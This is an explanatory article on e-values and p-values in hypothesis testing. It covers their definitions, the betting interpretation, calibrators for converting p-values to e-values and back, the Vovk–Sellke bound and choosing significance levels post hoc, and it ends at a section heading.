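# E-values and p-values as measures of evidence: conversion, post-hoc significance levels and the cost in power

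## What a p-value and an e-value are

A p-value and an e-value both measure how strongly data count against a hypothesis. The p-value is older and far more common. Ronald Fisher popularised it in the 1920s, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the hypothesis is false. The e-value got its name only around 2020, and large e-values, rather than small ones, count against the hypothesis. The p-value is defined by a bound on a probability, and the e-value by a bound on an average. Because of this difference, an e-value keeps its guarantee when a researcher chooses the tolerated error rate after seeing the data, but an ordinary p-value does not. The difference also means that tests based on e-values usually need more data to detect a real effect.

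### Testing a hypothesis

Suppose a gambler suspects that a coin favours heads and tosses it 20 times. The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the coin is fair. In research it is usually the claim that there is no effect, or that some rate is no higher than a stated value. A null hypothesis is *simple* if it fixes the probability of every outcome, as "the coin is fair" does, and *composite* if it covers many possibilities, as "the chance of heads is at most one half" does. The *alternative* is what may be true instead, for example that the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

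A test is a rule that uses the data to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose the gambler rejects at 15 or more heads in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives that many heads about 2.1% of the time, and the gambler then rejects a true null hypothesis, which is a *type I error*. The *significance level*, α, is the upper bound that the gambler sets on the probability of this error before tossing. The rule meets α = 0.05 but not α = 0.01. Rejecting at 14 or more heads would exceed even the 5% bound, because a fair coin gives 14 or more heads about 5.8% of the time.

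A test that never rejects the null hypothesis makes no type I errors but is useless, so we also judge a test by its *power*, the probability that it rejects the null when a stated alternative is true. Against a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the 15-head rule has a power of about 42%. Its power would be higher against a coin more biased toward heads.

### The p-value

Reporting only that a test rejected the null hypothesis does not distinguish 15 heads from 19. To separate the two results, the statistician picks a test statistic, a number that grows as the data fit the null hypothesis less well, and calculates the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. That probability is 0.021 for 15 heads and 0.00002 for 19.

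That is the usual recipe. The definition is a guarantee, and any statistic that meets it is a p-value however the statistician arrived at it. In the form that Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, give, a statistic P is valid if, under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows,

Pr(P ≤ α) ≤ α for every α between 0 and 1.

The test that rejects when P ≤ α therefore has a type I error of at most α. This guarantee holds for any fixed α, such as 0.05 or 0.01, but not for an α chosen after looking at P.

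A p-value of 0.021 also does not mean that the coin has a 2.1% probability of being fair. The calculation assumes a fair coin, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption.

### The e-value

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic E whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows:

E ≥ 0 and 𝔼[E] ≤ 1.

The expected value is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, define p-values through probabilities and e-values through expectations. They also distinguish the *e-variable*, the rule that assigns a number to every possible data set, from the *e-value*, the number it gives for the observed data. The researcher has to settle the rule before seeing the data, because otherwise the average in the definition is not the average of the procedure actually used.

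The definition is easy to satisfy. The constant 1 is an e-value, though it never gives evidence of anything. Another example is the *all-or-nothing e-value*, which equals 1/α if a given level-α test rejects and 0 if it does not. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is 1/α times the probability of rejection, so it is at most 1. Any ordinary test can therefore be rewritten as an e-value without changing its decisions.

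The e-values that people use in practice mostly descend from the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the data under an alternative divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. For 15 heads in 20 tosses, with 70% heads as the alternative, the ratio is (0.7/0.5)¹⁵ × (0.3/0.5)⁵, or about 12.1. To see that this is an e-value, write f₀ for the density of the data under a simple null hypothesis and f₁ for the density under the alternative, and average the ratio under the null:

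𝔼₀[f₁(X)/f₀(X)] = ∫ (f₁(x)/f₀(x)) f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1.

The null density cancels, leaving the total probability under the alternative. For coin tosses, a sum replaces the integral. The calculation holds even if the alternative is false or implausible, so a badly chosen f₁ still gives a valid e-value, though one that is seldom large.

*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) shows that the converse also holds. If E averages exactly 1 under a simple null hypothesis, then E(x)f₀(x) is nonnegative and sums to 1, so it is a probability distribution, and E is the likelihood ratio of that distribution to the null. Composite null hypotheses are harder because the average must stay at or below 1 under every distribution in the null. The usual textbook ratio for composite nulls, the maximized likelihood under the alternative divided by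 the maximized likelihood under the null, generally fails this condition.

### From an e-value to a test

An e-value gives a test through Markov's inequality, whose proof takes two lines. Fix α and look at the quantity αE. If αE is at least 1, then the number 1 is no larger than αE. If αE is below 1, then the number 0 is no larger than αE, since E is never negative. So the indicator of the event "αE ≥ 1", which equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, never exceeds αE. Taking averages under the null hypothesis,

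Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α 𝔼[E] ≤ α.

The rule "reject when e is at least 1/α" therefore has a type I error of at most α. The threshold is 20 at the 5% level and 100 at the 1% level.

The proof uses only the facts that E is nonnegative and has mean at most 1 under the null, so it works for every e-value. As Ramdas and Wang note, the bound is exact only when E takes just the two values 0 and 1/α, with mean 1. For any other e-value, the test rejects a true null less often than α. In the coin example, 15 heads give p = 0.021, which is low enough to reject at the 5% level, but e = 12.1, which is below the threshold of 20. Sixteen heads give e = 28.2, so the e-value test rejects at 16 heads or more, which a fair coin produces only 0.6% of the time.

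### The betting reading

An e-value is the payout of a bet. Someone claims that a distribution describes an outcome nobody has seen yet. A sceptic buys, for one unit of money, a ticket that pays E once the outcome is known. The condition 𝔼[E] ≤ 1 means that the sceptic does not gain on average if the claim is true. The sceptic who bet on a 70% coin and saw 15 heads turned one unit into 12.1.

Markov's inequality is then easy to see. If a one-unit ticket paid 20 or more with probability above 1/20, its average payoff would exceed 1, so the price would not be fair.

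Shafer calls the payoff a "betting score" and stresses that the stake can be as small as the bettor likes, so attitudes to risk do not matter. He also thinks the language of betting makes the role of luck clear, since everyone knows that a bet can win by chance. The betting interpretation also shows why the reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value. With p = 0.021, the best all-or-nothing bet in hindsight, at exactly that level, would have paid 1/0.021, or about 48 units, but the sceptic could have chosen it only by knowing the result in advance. An e-value is the payoff of a bet that somebody could have placed before seeing the result.

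How large a payoff counts as strong evidence is a matter of convention. Shafer suggests that multiplying the stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, uses a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, under which p-values of 5% and 1% correspond roughly to payoffs of √10 (about 3.2) and 10. These payoffs are far below 20 and 100 because the rule is meant to grade evidence, not to bound an error rate.

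### A normal mean

Calculations are easier with a normal distribution than with the coin, because the number of heads must be whole. The standard example tests whether a normal distribution with known variance has mean 0, when the only alternative of interest is a positive mean. Given n independent measurements with standard deviation σ, let X be their sum divided by σ√n. X has variance 1 whatever the mean, and under the null hypothesis it follows the standard normal distribution. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least X, which is 5% when X = 1.645.

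For an e-value, pick a positive number λ and take the likelihood ratio of a normal distribution with mean λ to one with mean 0, both with variance 1:

exp(−(X − λ)²/2) / exp(−X²/2) = exp(λX − λ²/2).

The integral above shows that this e-value averages 1 when the mean is 0. It is also an e-value for the composite null hypothesis "the mean is 0 or less", because if X has mean m, it averages exp(λm), which is at most 1 when m is 0 or less.

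The number λ is the value of the mean on which the sceptic bets, in the units of X. A true mean of μ per measurement gives X a mean of μ√n/σ, so a sceptic who expects a particular μ would set λ to that. In the formula, λX is the reward for a large observation, and λ²/2 acts as the price of the bet. The bet makes money only if X exceeds λ/2. The payoffs for several choices are:

| λ | X = 1 (p = 0.159) | X = 2 (p = 0.023) | X = 3 (p = 0.0013) |
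|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.40 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 4.48 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 4.48 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.08 | 12.2 |

Within each column, the e-value changes with λ but the p-value does not. A timid bet (λ = 0.5) seldom loses much but returns less than 4 times the stake even at X = 3. A bold bet (λ = 5) returns little unless the effect is very large. At X = 2, the p-value of 0.023 would pass as significant, while a sceptic who chose λ = 5 would have lost 92% of the stake. Ramdas and Wang use this case to warn that the two numbers can lead to opposite conclusions. A value of 2 is unusual if the mean is 0 but far more unusual if the mean is 5, so a small e-value may only mean that the sceptic bet on the wrong alternative. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) point out in *E-values as statistical evidence* that, in general, a small e-value need not support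 the null hypothesis.

The best λ in hindsight is X itself, which pays exp(X²/2). This payoff is not an e-value because its average under the null hypothesis is infinite, as the factor exp(X²/2) exactly cancels the tails of the normal density. The sceptic therefore has to choose λ before seeing X. If λ overestimates the true mean of X, the bet still makes money more than half the time as long as λ is less than twice that mean. A sceptic with no clear idea of the effect can split the unit stake among several values of λ. The total payoff is still an e-value, because each part is a fair bet.

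### Where the idea and the name came from

E-values are in one sense about a century old, because likelihood ratios are. The betting side goes back to Jean Ville, whose 1939 thesis tested the laws of probability with betting strategies that never go into debt. Ville was criticizing Richard von Mises's theory of probability and had no interest in statistical testing. In the 1960s Herbert Robbins and his collaborators turned related mathematics into statistical methods that stay valid while data keep arriving. According to Ramdas and Wang, Robbins already multiplied what are now called e-values, though he had no word for them.

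Vladimir Vovk took up Ville's idea in *A logic of probability, with application to the foundations of statistics* (1993). The abstract lists "Ville's principle of the excluded gambling strategy" as a basis of the approach. The paper also contains an early form of the calibrator, a function that turns any p-value into an e-value.

Several groups then arrived at the same object within about a year. Shafer's paper on betting scores appeared in March 2019. In June, Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen posted a paper that at first called the object an "s-value", for "safe". Vovk (2019), in *Non-algorithmic theory of randomness*, lists these names along with "i-value", for "integral", which colleagues at Royal Holloway had used around 2000 for its reciprocal. He explains that the "e" refers to expectation, as the "p" in "p-value" refers to probability. Vovk and Wang's paper followed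 in December 2019, and in a video call in 2020 Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang settled on "e-value".

The e-value defined here is different from two other quantities with the same name. The "E-value" that the BLAST software reports to biologists is the number of equally good matches to expect by chance, so a *small* value is significant. Epidemiologists use "E-value" for a measure of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a result.

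## Converting p-values into e-values and back

Most published tests report a p-value and no e-value, so a researcher whose method accepts only e-values has to convert, usually without the original data. The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, and the two give the same decision at the 5% level, where a test rejects when e is at least 20 or p is at most 0.05. The reciprocal of a p-value is not a valid e-value, however, and the functions that do convert p-values into valid e-values return much less than 1/p at nearly every p.

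### Why 1/p is not an e-value

When the null hypothesis is true and the test statistic is continuous, like the normal X of the previous section, the p-value is uniform, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of its reciprocal is then

𝔼[1/P] = ∫₀¹ (1/p) dp = ∞,

while an e-value may average at most 1. P-values between 0.1 and 1 alone contribute ln 10, or about 2.3, to this integral. Those between 0.01 and 0.1 are ten times rarer, but their reciprocals are ten times larger, so they add another 2.3, and so does every further factor of ten. Rescaling does not help, since an infinite average divided by a million is still infinite.

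### Which functions do work

A *calibrator* is a decreasing function f that turns every valid p-value into a valid e-value, whatever the null hypothesis. ("Decreasing" allows flat stretches.) The person who applies f need not know which test produced p. That sounds hard to guarantee, but Vovk and Wang reduce it to one integral: a decreasing function f from [0, 1] to [0, ∞] is a calibrator if and only if

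∫₀¹ f(p) dp ≤ 1.

One half of the proof shows that a calibrator f cannot have an integral above 1. A uniform P is a valid p-value, and f(P) then has expectation ∫₀¹ f(p) dp, which must be at most 1 for f(P) to be an e-value.

For the other half, let P be any valid p-value and U a uniform variable. Validity means that Pr(P ≤ x) ≤ x = Pr(U ≤ x), so P is small no more often than U is. Because f is decreasing, f(P) exceeds a number y exactly when P lies below some cutoff. Hence

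Pr(f(P) > y) ≤ Pr(f(U) > y) for every y ≥ 0.

The average of a nonnegative variable X is the integral of ℙ(X ≥ y) over all y from 0 upward, so 𝔼[f(P)] ≤ 𝔼[f(U)] = ∫₀¹ f(p) dp ≤ 1. The argument applies to each distribution in the null hypothesis separately, so it also holds for composite hypotheses.

Some calibrators give smaller e-values than necessary. For example, if f integrates to 0.9, then f + 0.1 is also a calibrator and is larger everywhere. Vovk and Wang call a calibrator *admissible* if no other calibrator is at least as large at every p and larger at some p. They show that f is admissible exactly when it integrates to 1, is infinite at p = 0 and is continuous from the left. In practice only the integral matters, because the other two conditions can be met by making f infinite at 0 and giving it the higher of the two available values at each jump, which doesn't change the integral.

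Any two different admissible calibrators cross, because both integrate to 1 and so neither can be larger everywhere. No calibrator is therefore best in general, and choosing one means deciding which p-values should get larger e-values.

Every calibrator f also satisfies f(p) ≤ 1/p for every p. Because f is decreasing, it is at least f(p) between 0 and p, so that interval contributes at least p·f(p) to the integral, which is at most 1. Equality holds at a given p only if f equals 1/p from 0 to p and zero beyond it. This function is the all-or-nothing e-value of the previous section, written as a calibrator.

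In 1987, according to Vovk and Wang, James Berger and Mohan Delampady raised the idea of turning p-values into Bayes factors and called it "ridiculous". Vovk proposed a family of calibrators in 1993, and Bayesian statisticians rediscovered the family in 2001. Shafer, Vovk and two colleagues first described the class of all calibrators in 2011.

### Particular calibrators

The 1993 family is f(p) = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. Every member integrates to 1, and any calibrator that does so is a probability density on [0, 1]. Because the uniform density equals 1 everywhere, f(p) is the likelihood ratio between "p has density f" and "p is uniform". The choice of κ is therefore a bet on how p-values behave when the null hypothesis is false. With κ = 1/2, the bet is that p falls below 0.05 about 22% of the time, and with κ = 0.1, about 74% of the time.

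A researcher with no view on κ can average over all its values:

∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dκ = (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²).

This mixture is still a calibrator, because an average of functions that integrate to 1 also integrates to 1. For very small p it behaves like 1/(p (ln p)²), which is closer to the ceiling 1/p than any single κ gets. But p may have to be extremely small before the mixture exceeds the calibrator for a given κ. At p = 0.001, the mixture gives 20.8 and κ = 0.1 gives 50.1.

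Shafer's calibrator is p^(−1/2) − 1, which integrates to 2 − 1 = 1. Averaging it with the constant 1 gives the κ = 1/2 calibrator, 1/(2√p), so a sceptic who uses κ = 1/2 puts half the stake on Shafer's bet and keeps the other half. Shafer's calibrator therefore gives a larger e-value whenever the bet makes a profit (p < 1/4), but it gives 0 at p = 1, where the κ = 1/2 calibrator gives 1/2.

Vovk and Wang also describe a calibrator that equals 2/(p (ln p)²) when p is at most about 0.135 and 0 otherwise. For small p, it is about twice as large as the mixture, but an ordinary disappointing result such as p = 0.2 gives an e-value of 0. Ramdas and Wang add two mild calibrators, −ln p and 2(1 − p). The second never exceeds 2, and they suggest such functions mainly for multiplying many independent e-values.

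The all-or-nothing calibrator keeps only whether the level-α test rejects, so p = 0.049 and p = 0.0000001 both become e = 20 when α = 0.05. Bounded e-values are sometimes an advantage. *Improving the adjusted Benjamini–Hochberg method using e-values in knockoff-assisted variable selection* (2026) uses e-values from one set of tests only as weights on the p-values of a second set, and reports simulations in which unbounded calibrators produced extreme weights that made the combined results noisier.

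The normal likelihood ratio is also a calibrator. Let z be the value of X that has p-value p in the one-sided normal test. Then the e-value exp(λz − λ²/2) from the previous section is a decreasing function of p that integrates to 1, so it converts p-values from any test, normal or not, into e-values. Ramdas and Wang prove more generally that, for a simple null hypothesis under which some continuous variable exists, every e-value is a calibrator applied to some p-value.

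The table shows what these functions return, and how small p must be for the result to reach 20.

| Conversion | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 | p needed for e = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κp^(κ−1), κ = 1/2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 0.0006 |
| κp^(κ−1), κ = 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 50.1 | 0.0028 |
| Mixture over κ | 1.8 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 20.8 | 0.0011 |
| Shafer, p^(−1/2) − 1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 30.6 | 0.0023 |
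| 2/(p (ln p)²), zero above 0.135 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 14.2 | 41.9 | 0.0029 |
| Normal likelihood ratio, λ = 2 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 | 65.4 | 0.0062 |
| All-or-nothing, α = 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 |
| All-or-nothing, α = 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Vovk–Sellke bound (not an e-value) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 53.3 | 0.0032 |
| 1/p (not an e-value) | 20 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

Excluding the all-or-nothing rows, a p-value must fall to between 0.0006 and 0.006, depending on the row, before its e-value justifies rejection at the 5% level. The rows that allow rejection at higher p-values give smaller e-values when p is large. At p = 0.5, the e-value is 0.71 for κ = 1/2, 0.41 for Shafer's calibrator and 0.14 for the normal likelihood ratio.

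### The Vovk–Sellke bound

It is tempting to choose κ after seeing p. For a given p, the value of κp^(κ−1) is largest where 1/κ + ln p = 0, that is, at κ = −1/ln p. This is 0.33 when p = 0.05 and 0.14 when p = 0.001. Substituting it back gives

−1/(e·p·ln p) for p < 1/e, and 1 for larger p,

where e is the constant 2.718…, not an e-value. Statisticians call this the Vovk–Sellke bound.

The bound is not an e-value because κ changes with the observed p, so no single calibrator equals it at every p. Its integral over [0, 1] is infinite, whereas a calibrator's can be at most 1. The integral diverges slowly, and p-values above one in a million contribute only about 1.6. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the same warning, then uses the formula for κ legitimately by choosing κ to suit an evidence threshold rather than an observed p-value. For a threshold of 20, fixed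 in advance, the formula gives κ = 0.17. The resulting calibrator reaches 20 at p = 0.0032, the largest p at which any member of the family does.

The word "bound" is also misleading because the formula gives the maximum only within the κ family, and other calibrators can exceed it. In the table, Shafer's calibrator exceeds it at p = 0.05 and p = 0.01, and the normal likelihood ratio with λ = 2 exceeds it at all four p-values. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, describes the formula as a "rough and ready" upper bound on the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis and says it works well for the common normal tests.

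The bound became well known through an argument that p = 0.05 is weak evidence. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, took the bound's reciprocal, −e·p·ln p, as the lowest odds of the null hypothesis to the alternative that the data could support. At p = 0.05 these odds are 0.407, or roughly 1 to 2.5, so if the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the null hypothesis would still have a probability of at least 29%.

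Sellke and colleagues supported the formula with a simulation that does not rely on it. They simulated a long series of drug trials with normal data, in which half the drugs do nothing, and collected the trials with p-values near 0.05. At least 23% of those trials involve drugs that do nothing, whatever the effects of the working drugs are, and typically the share is close to 50%. Near p = 0.01, the share is at least 7% and typically about 15%. They explain that p lands between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials when a drug does nothing, and in at most 3.7% when it works, because a weak effect seldom produces so small a p-value and a strong one usually produces a smaller one. A p-value in that range can therefore favour the alternative by at most 3.7 to 1.

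In *Three Recommendations for Improving the Use of p-Values*, Berger and Benjamin (2019) recommend lowering the threshold for claiming a new discovery from 0.05 to 0.005, which raises the bound from about 2.5 to 13.9. They would call results with p-values between the two thresholds "suggestive". A 2018 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* with 72 authors had made the same proposal. As evidence that the bound is realistic, Berger and Benjamin plotted a Bayes factor against the p-value for each study in collections of published significant results, including 272 epidemiological and 314 ecological studies. The most favourable Bayes factors lay close to the bound.

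The Bayesian calculation behind the argument puts a lump of prior probability, often one half, on the effect being exactly zero. Error Statistics' *why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) objects to this assumption. Without the lump, the p-value tends to be close to the posterior probability of the null hypothesis, as George Casella and Roger Berger showed in 1987. James Berger and Daniel Benjamin accept that their bound applies only when an exact null hypothesis is plausible. An exact null is more plausible when testing whether a gene is linked to a disease than when comparing two drugs, one of which might be slightly better or worse than the other.

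Sellke and colleagues concede that their calibration is biased against the null hypothesis, since it assumes whichever alternative is least favourable to the null. A small upper bound on the Bayes factor against the null is therefore informative, because the evidence can be no stronger than the bound. A large bound is harder to interpret because, as *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) points out, the actual Bayes factor may be far below it.

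This dispute does not affect true calibrators. Shafer's calibrator gives an e-value of 3.5 at p = 0.05 without using a prior probability, and its guarantee holds for both one-sided and exact null hypotheses. The e-value is not the odds that the null hypothesis is false.

### From an e-value to a p-value

This direction has a single answer. A function g that turns every e-value into a valid p-value can do no better than

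g(e) = min(1, 1/e).

This conversion is valid by Markov's inequality, since Pr(1/E ≤ α) = Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α. To show that no valid conversion gives a smaller p-value at any e-value, suppose that some valid g does so at t, so that g(t) < min(1, 1/t).

If g(t) is less than 1/t for some t greater than 1, then g does not always convert an e-value into a valid p-value. Under the null hypothesis, an e-value can equal t with probability 1/t and 0 otherwise, since its average is then exactly 1. The converted p-value equals g(t) with probability at least 1/t, which is more than g(t). But a valid p-value is g(t) or smaller with probability at most g(t).

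If t is at most 1, take the e-value that always equals t. The converted p-value then always equals g(t), which is less than 1. A valid p-value is at most g(t) with probability at most g(t), so g again fails. Every valid g therefore satisfies g(e) ≥ min(1, 1/e) for every e, and min(1, 1/e) is the only admissible conversion.

Under a true null hypothesis, an e-value can equal 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Converting e = 100 into p = 0.005 would then give p = 0.005 in 1% of cases, twice as often as the definition of a p-value allows.

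The proof relies on a worst case that may be far from the e-value at hand. In the coin example, 15 heads gave e = 12.1, so 1/e is 0.083. But anyone who knows the rule that produced the e-value can calculate that a fair coin yields 12.1 or more with probability 0.021, which is the original p-value. Ramdas and Wang note that this amounts to treating the e-value as an ordinary test statistic. The resulting p-value is smaller than 1/e but lacks its stronger guarantee, which lets researchers choose the significance level after seeing the data.

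Randomization can also improve on 1/E. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the data, then U/E is a valid p-value, because Pr(U ≤ αE) = 𝔼[min(αE, 1)] ≤ α, and it is smaller than 1/E in all but degenerate cases. However, two analysts with identical data would report different p-values.

### What a round trip loses

Shafer's calibrator converts p = 0.05 into e = 3.5, and taking the reciprocal gives p = 0.29. Ramdas and Wang work through p = 0.01, which becomes e = 9 and then p = 0.11, and they advise against converting back and forth. Each further round trip loses more evidence. In their example, p = 0.11 becomes e = 2 and then p = 0.5, which becomes e = 0.41 and then p = 1.

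Part of the loss arises because the calibrator must be chosen before p is known. Shafer's calibrator has a total integral of 1, and 60% of that lies above p = 0.05, assigned to results that did not happen. Most of the remaining 40% goes to p-values well below 0.05. An all-or-nothing bet with α = 0.05 would have given an e-value of 20 for the same result, which converts back to p = 0.05 with no loss, but only because its α happened to match the p-value.

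The rest of the loss comes from Markov's inequality. If P is uniform, then P^(−1/2) − 1 is at least t with probability 1/(1 + t)². For t = 3.47 this is 0.05, so someone who knows that the e-value came from Shafer's calibrator can recover the original p-value exactly. Someone who sees only 3.47, without knowing which rule produced it, has to allow for an e-value that takes just the values 0 and 3.47, for which the correct p-value is 0.29.

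Converting an e-value into a p-value and back also loses evidence. An e-value of 100 becomes p = 0.01, which changes no test decision at a pre-set level α, because E ≥ 1/α exactly when 1/E ≤ α. Converting p = 0.01 back with Shafer's calibrator gives only e = 9. The reciprocal, 100, would have been valid here because this p-value came from an e-value. But nobody can tell that from 0.01 alone, and the calibrator has to be valid for a p-value that is uniform under the null hypothesis.

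### p*-values

The round trip passes through a factor of 2 that Wang (2020), in *Testing with p\*-values*, isolates with a weaker notion of p-value. For an ordinary p-value, each quantile under the null hypothesis has to be at least as large as that of a uniform variable. For a p*-value, this only has to hold on average. If G(u) is the value that P falls below with probability u, the condition is

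∫₀ᵛ G(u) du ≥ v²/2 for every v between 0 and 1,

which means that the lowest 10% of values average at least 0.05, the lowest 20% average at least 0.10, and so on.

A common example is the *mid p-value*, which statisticians use for counts. It includes only half the probability of the observed outcome, so for 15 heads in 20 tosses it is 0.013 instead of 0.021. It is a p*-value but not an ordinary p-value, because a fair coin produces a mid p-value that small 2.1% of the time. Wang proves that the p*-values are exactly the weighted averages of ordinary p-values, which may depend on each other in any way, and that every p*-value can be written as an equally weighted average of three ordinary p-values. Doubling a p*-value gives an ordinary p-value, and no smaller multiplier works for all p*-values.

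An e-value e converts into the p*-value 1/(2e), capped at 1. The 2 comes from the randomised conversion U/E, an ordinary p-value in which U is uniform on [0, 1] and independent of E. U has mean one half, so averaging U/E over U gives 1/(2E). Doubling the p*-value gives the p-value 1/e, so e = 100 becomes a p*-value of 0.005 and then a p-value of 0.01. Wang shows that no other conversion gives a smaller p*-value wherever the result is below one half.

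Any convex calibrator also converts p*-values into e-values without correction. Convex calibrators include the κ family, its mixture and Shafer's calibrator, but not the all-or-nothing calibrator, which has a jump. Using p*-values can give larger e-values for discrete data. For 15 heads, Shafer's calibrator gives valid e-values of 7.7 from the mid p-value of 0.013 and 6.0 from the ordinary p-value of 0.021.

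For some e-values, 1/(2e) is an ordinary p-value. This holds whenever the density of E under the null hypothesis is decreasing, as it is when E comes from applying Shafer's calibrator to a uniform p-value. Someone who knows only that the density decreases can convert e = 3.5 into p = 0.14 instead of 0.29, which recovers part of the evidence lost in the round trip.

### Learning the calibrator from a stream of p-values

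Calibrators chosen without regard to the test are usually weak. Chugg and colleagues write that the resulting e-values grow far more slowly under the alternative than e-values designed for the problem. In the normal example with X = 3, Shafer's calibrator gives 26, while the likelihood ratio with λ = 3 gives 90. Later sections quantify the loss of power. It is better to build the e-value directly from the data when they are available. When only p-values are available, there are two ways to improve on a generic calibrator, one of which is to learn a good calibrator from earlier p-values.

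Hore, Wang and Ramdas (2026), in *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration*, start from the fact that admissible calibrators are decreasing densities on [0, 1]. Suppose that under the alternative the p-value has density q, and that q is decreasing, as it is for the one-sided normal test. The calibrator with the largest expected logarithm is then q itself, because for any other calibrator h

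𝔼[ln q(P)] − 𝔼[ln h(P)] = ∫₀¹ q(p) ln(q(p)/h(p)) dp ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from h to q, which is never negative. Finding the best calibrator therefore means estimating a decreasing density.

A single p-value does not show which calibrator would work best, but a laboratory that repeatedly tests the same null hypothesis can learn this from earlier tests. At each step, the method chooses a calibrator using only the earlier p-values, applies it to the new one and multiplies the running product by the result. Because the calibrator does not depend on the p-value it converts, the product remains a valid e-value, provided that each new p-value is valid given the earlier ones. Hore and colleagues study two ways of choosing the calibrator. One fits the decreasing density that makes the past p-values most likely, which is a step function. The other mixes a fixed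 list of calibrators, weighting each in proportion to the product it would have given so far.

They prove that both methods eventually accumulate evidence at the same rate per observation as the best calibrator. On the logarithmic scale, the expected total shortfall grows no faster than the cube root of the number of observations, while the evidence grows in proportion to that number. The theorem assumes that the p-values are independent, with a density bounded above and away from zero. This excludes the normal test that motivates the method, where the density is unbounded near p = 0 and falls to zero at p = 1.

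The simulations suggest that the methods also work well outside those conditions. Hore and colleagues generated sequences of 2,000 normal observations whose mean shifted after the 500th, and computed each p-value from the rank of the new observation among the earlier ones. They ran 100 repetitions for each of three shift sizes (0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations), and both learned calibrators eventually detected the change at the 10% level. The mixture over κ performed comparably only when the shift was large, and a nearly flat two-step calibrator did better than the mixture when the shift was small. With a learned calibrator, the analyst does not have to guess whether the shift will be large or small.

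### Fitting the conversion to one null hypothesis

The other way to do better is to use a rule made for one testing problem. Clerico observed in *ERCIM News* in 2026 that calibrators lose power because they must work for every null hypothesis at once. Once the data space and the null hypothesis are fixed, each e-value corresponds to one p-value, its reciprocal. These reciprocals, the post-hoc p-values of the next section, form a strict subset of all p-values for the problem. Clerico proposes looking for a rule that moves any p-value into this subset, leaves those already there unchanged, and turns smaller p-values into larger e-values.

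The coin shows what is at stake. With 20 tosses the p-value can take only 21 values, so 1/P has a finite average under a fair coin, about 8.05. Dividing by that average gives 1/(8.05·P), which is a valid e-value for this null hypothesis, though it would not be valid for others. The results for the three interesting outcomes are:

| Heads in 20 tosses | p-value | Shafer's calibrator | 1/(8.05·p) | Likelihood ratio, 70% heads |
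|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.021 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| 16 | 0.0059 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 28.2 |
| 17 | 0.0013 | 26.9 | 96.4 | 65.9 |

The fitted conversion reaches 20 at 16 heads, where Shafer's calibrator does not. It also preserves the order of the evidence, and it would change nothing if 1/P already averaged 1. But it fails in the most common case, a uniform p-value, because 1/P then has an infinite average and dividing by it gives 0. A useful rule would have to reshape the p-value, not just rescale it. Clerico gives no such rule, and describes the direction as largely unexplored and a canonical construction as potentially difficult.

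## Choosing the significance level after seeing the data

The reciprocal of an e-value is a p-value, usually larger than the one an ordinary test would give for the same data, but it lets the researcher choose the significance level after seeing the result. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, although researchers often use them as if they did.

### Roving alphas

Suppose an epidemiologist runs a drug trial without fixing α in advance. If p is 0.01, she rejects the null hypothesis "at the 1% level", and if p is 0.05, she rejects it "at the 5% level". Chugg, Lardy and colleagues use this example in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2026) and point out that if she would reject this way for every p up to 0.10, she rejects a true null hypothesis 10% of the time, whatever level she reports. Steven Goodman called the practice "the problem of roving alphas" in 1993, and later authors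 have documented it in medicine, psychology and business research.

The guarantee of a p-value holds only when α is fixed in advance, but the epidemiologist's α depends on P. In the extreme case she sets α equal to P, so P ≤ α always holds.

Her mistake is understandable, because with α fixed at 0.05, p-values of 0.04 and one in a million lead to the same decision. Scientists still report the p-value alongside the decision. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, objects that the theory behind the decision gives the reported p-value no role. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed that theory around 1930. It treats a test as a rule for acting with a known error rate, and it doesn't specify how to act differently when p is far below α.

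Nearly everyone in a field uses α = 0.05, and this convention keeps researchers from choosing a level to suit their data. Hemerik and Koning (2025) warn in *Choosing alpha post hoc* that the campaign to lower the threshold to 0.005 could remove this protection if only some journals follow it. A researcher would then submit to a journal that requires 0.005 if she found p = 0.003, and to one that accepts 0.05 if she found p = 0.03. They stress that this harms the researcher as well as the published record, because she can no longer interpret her own test.

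### Size distortion

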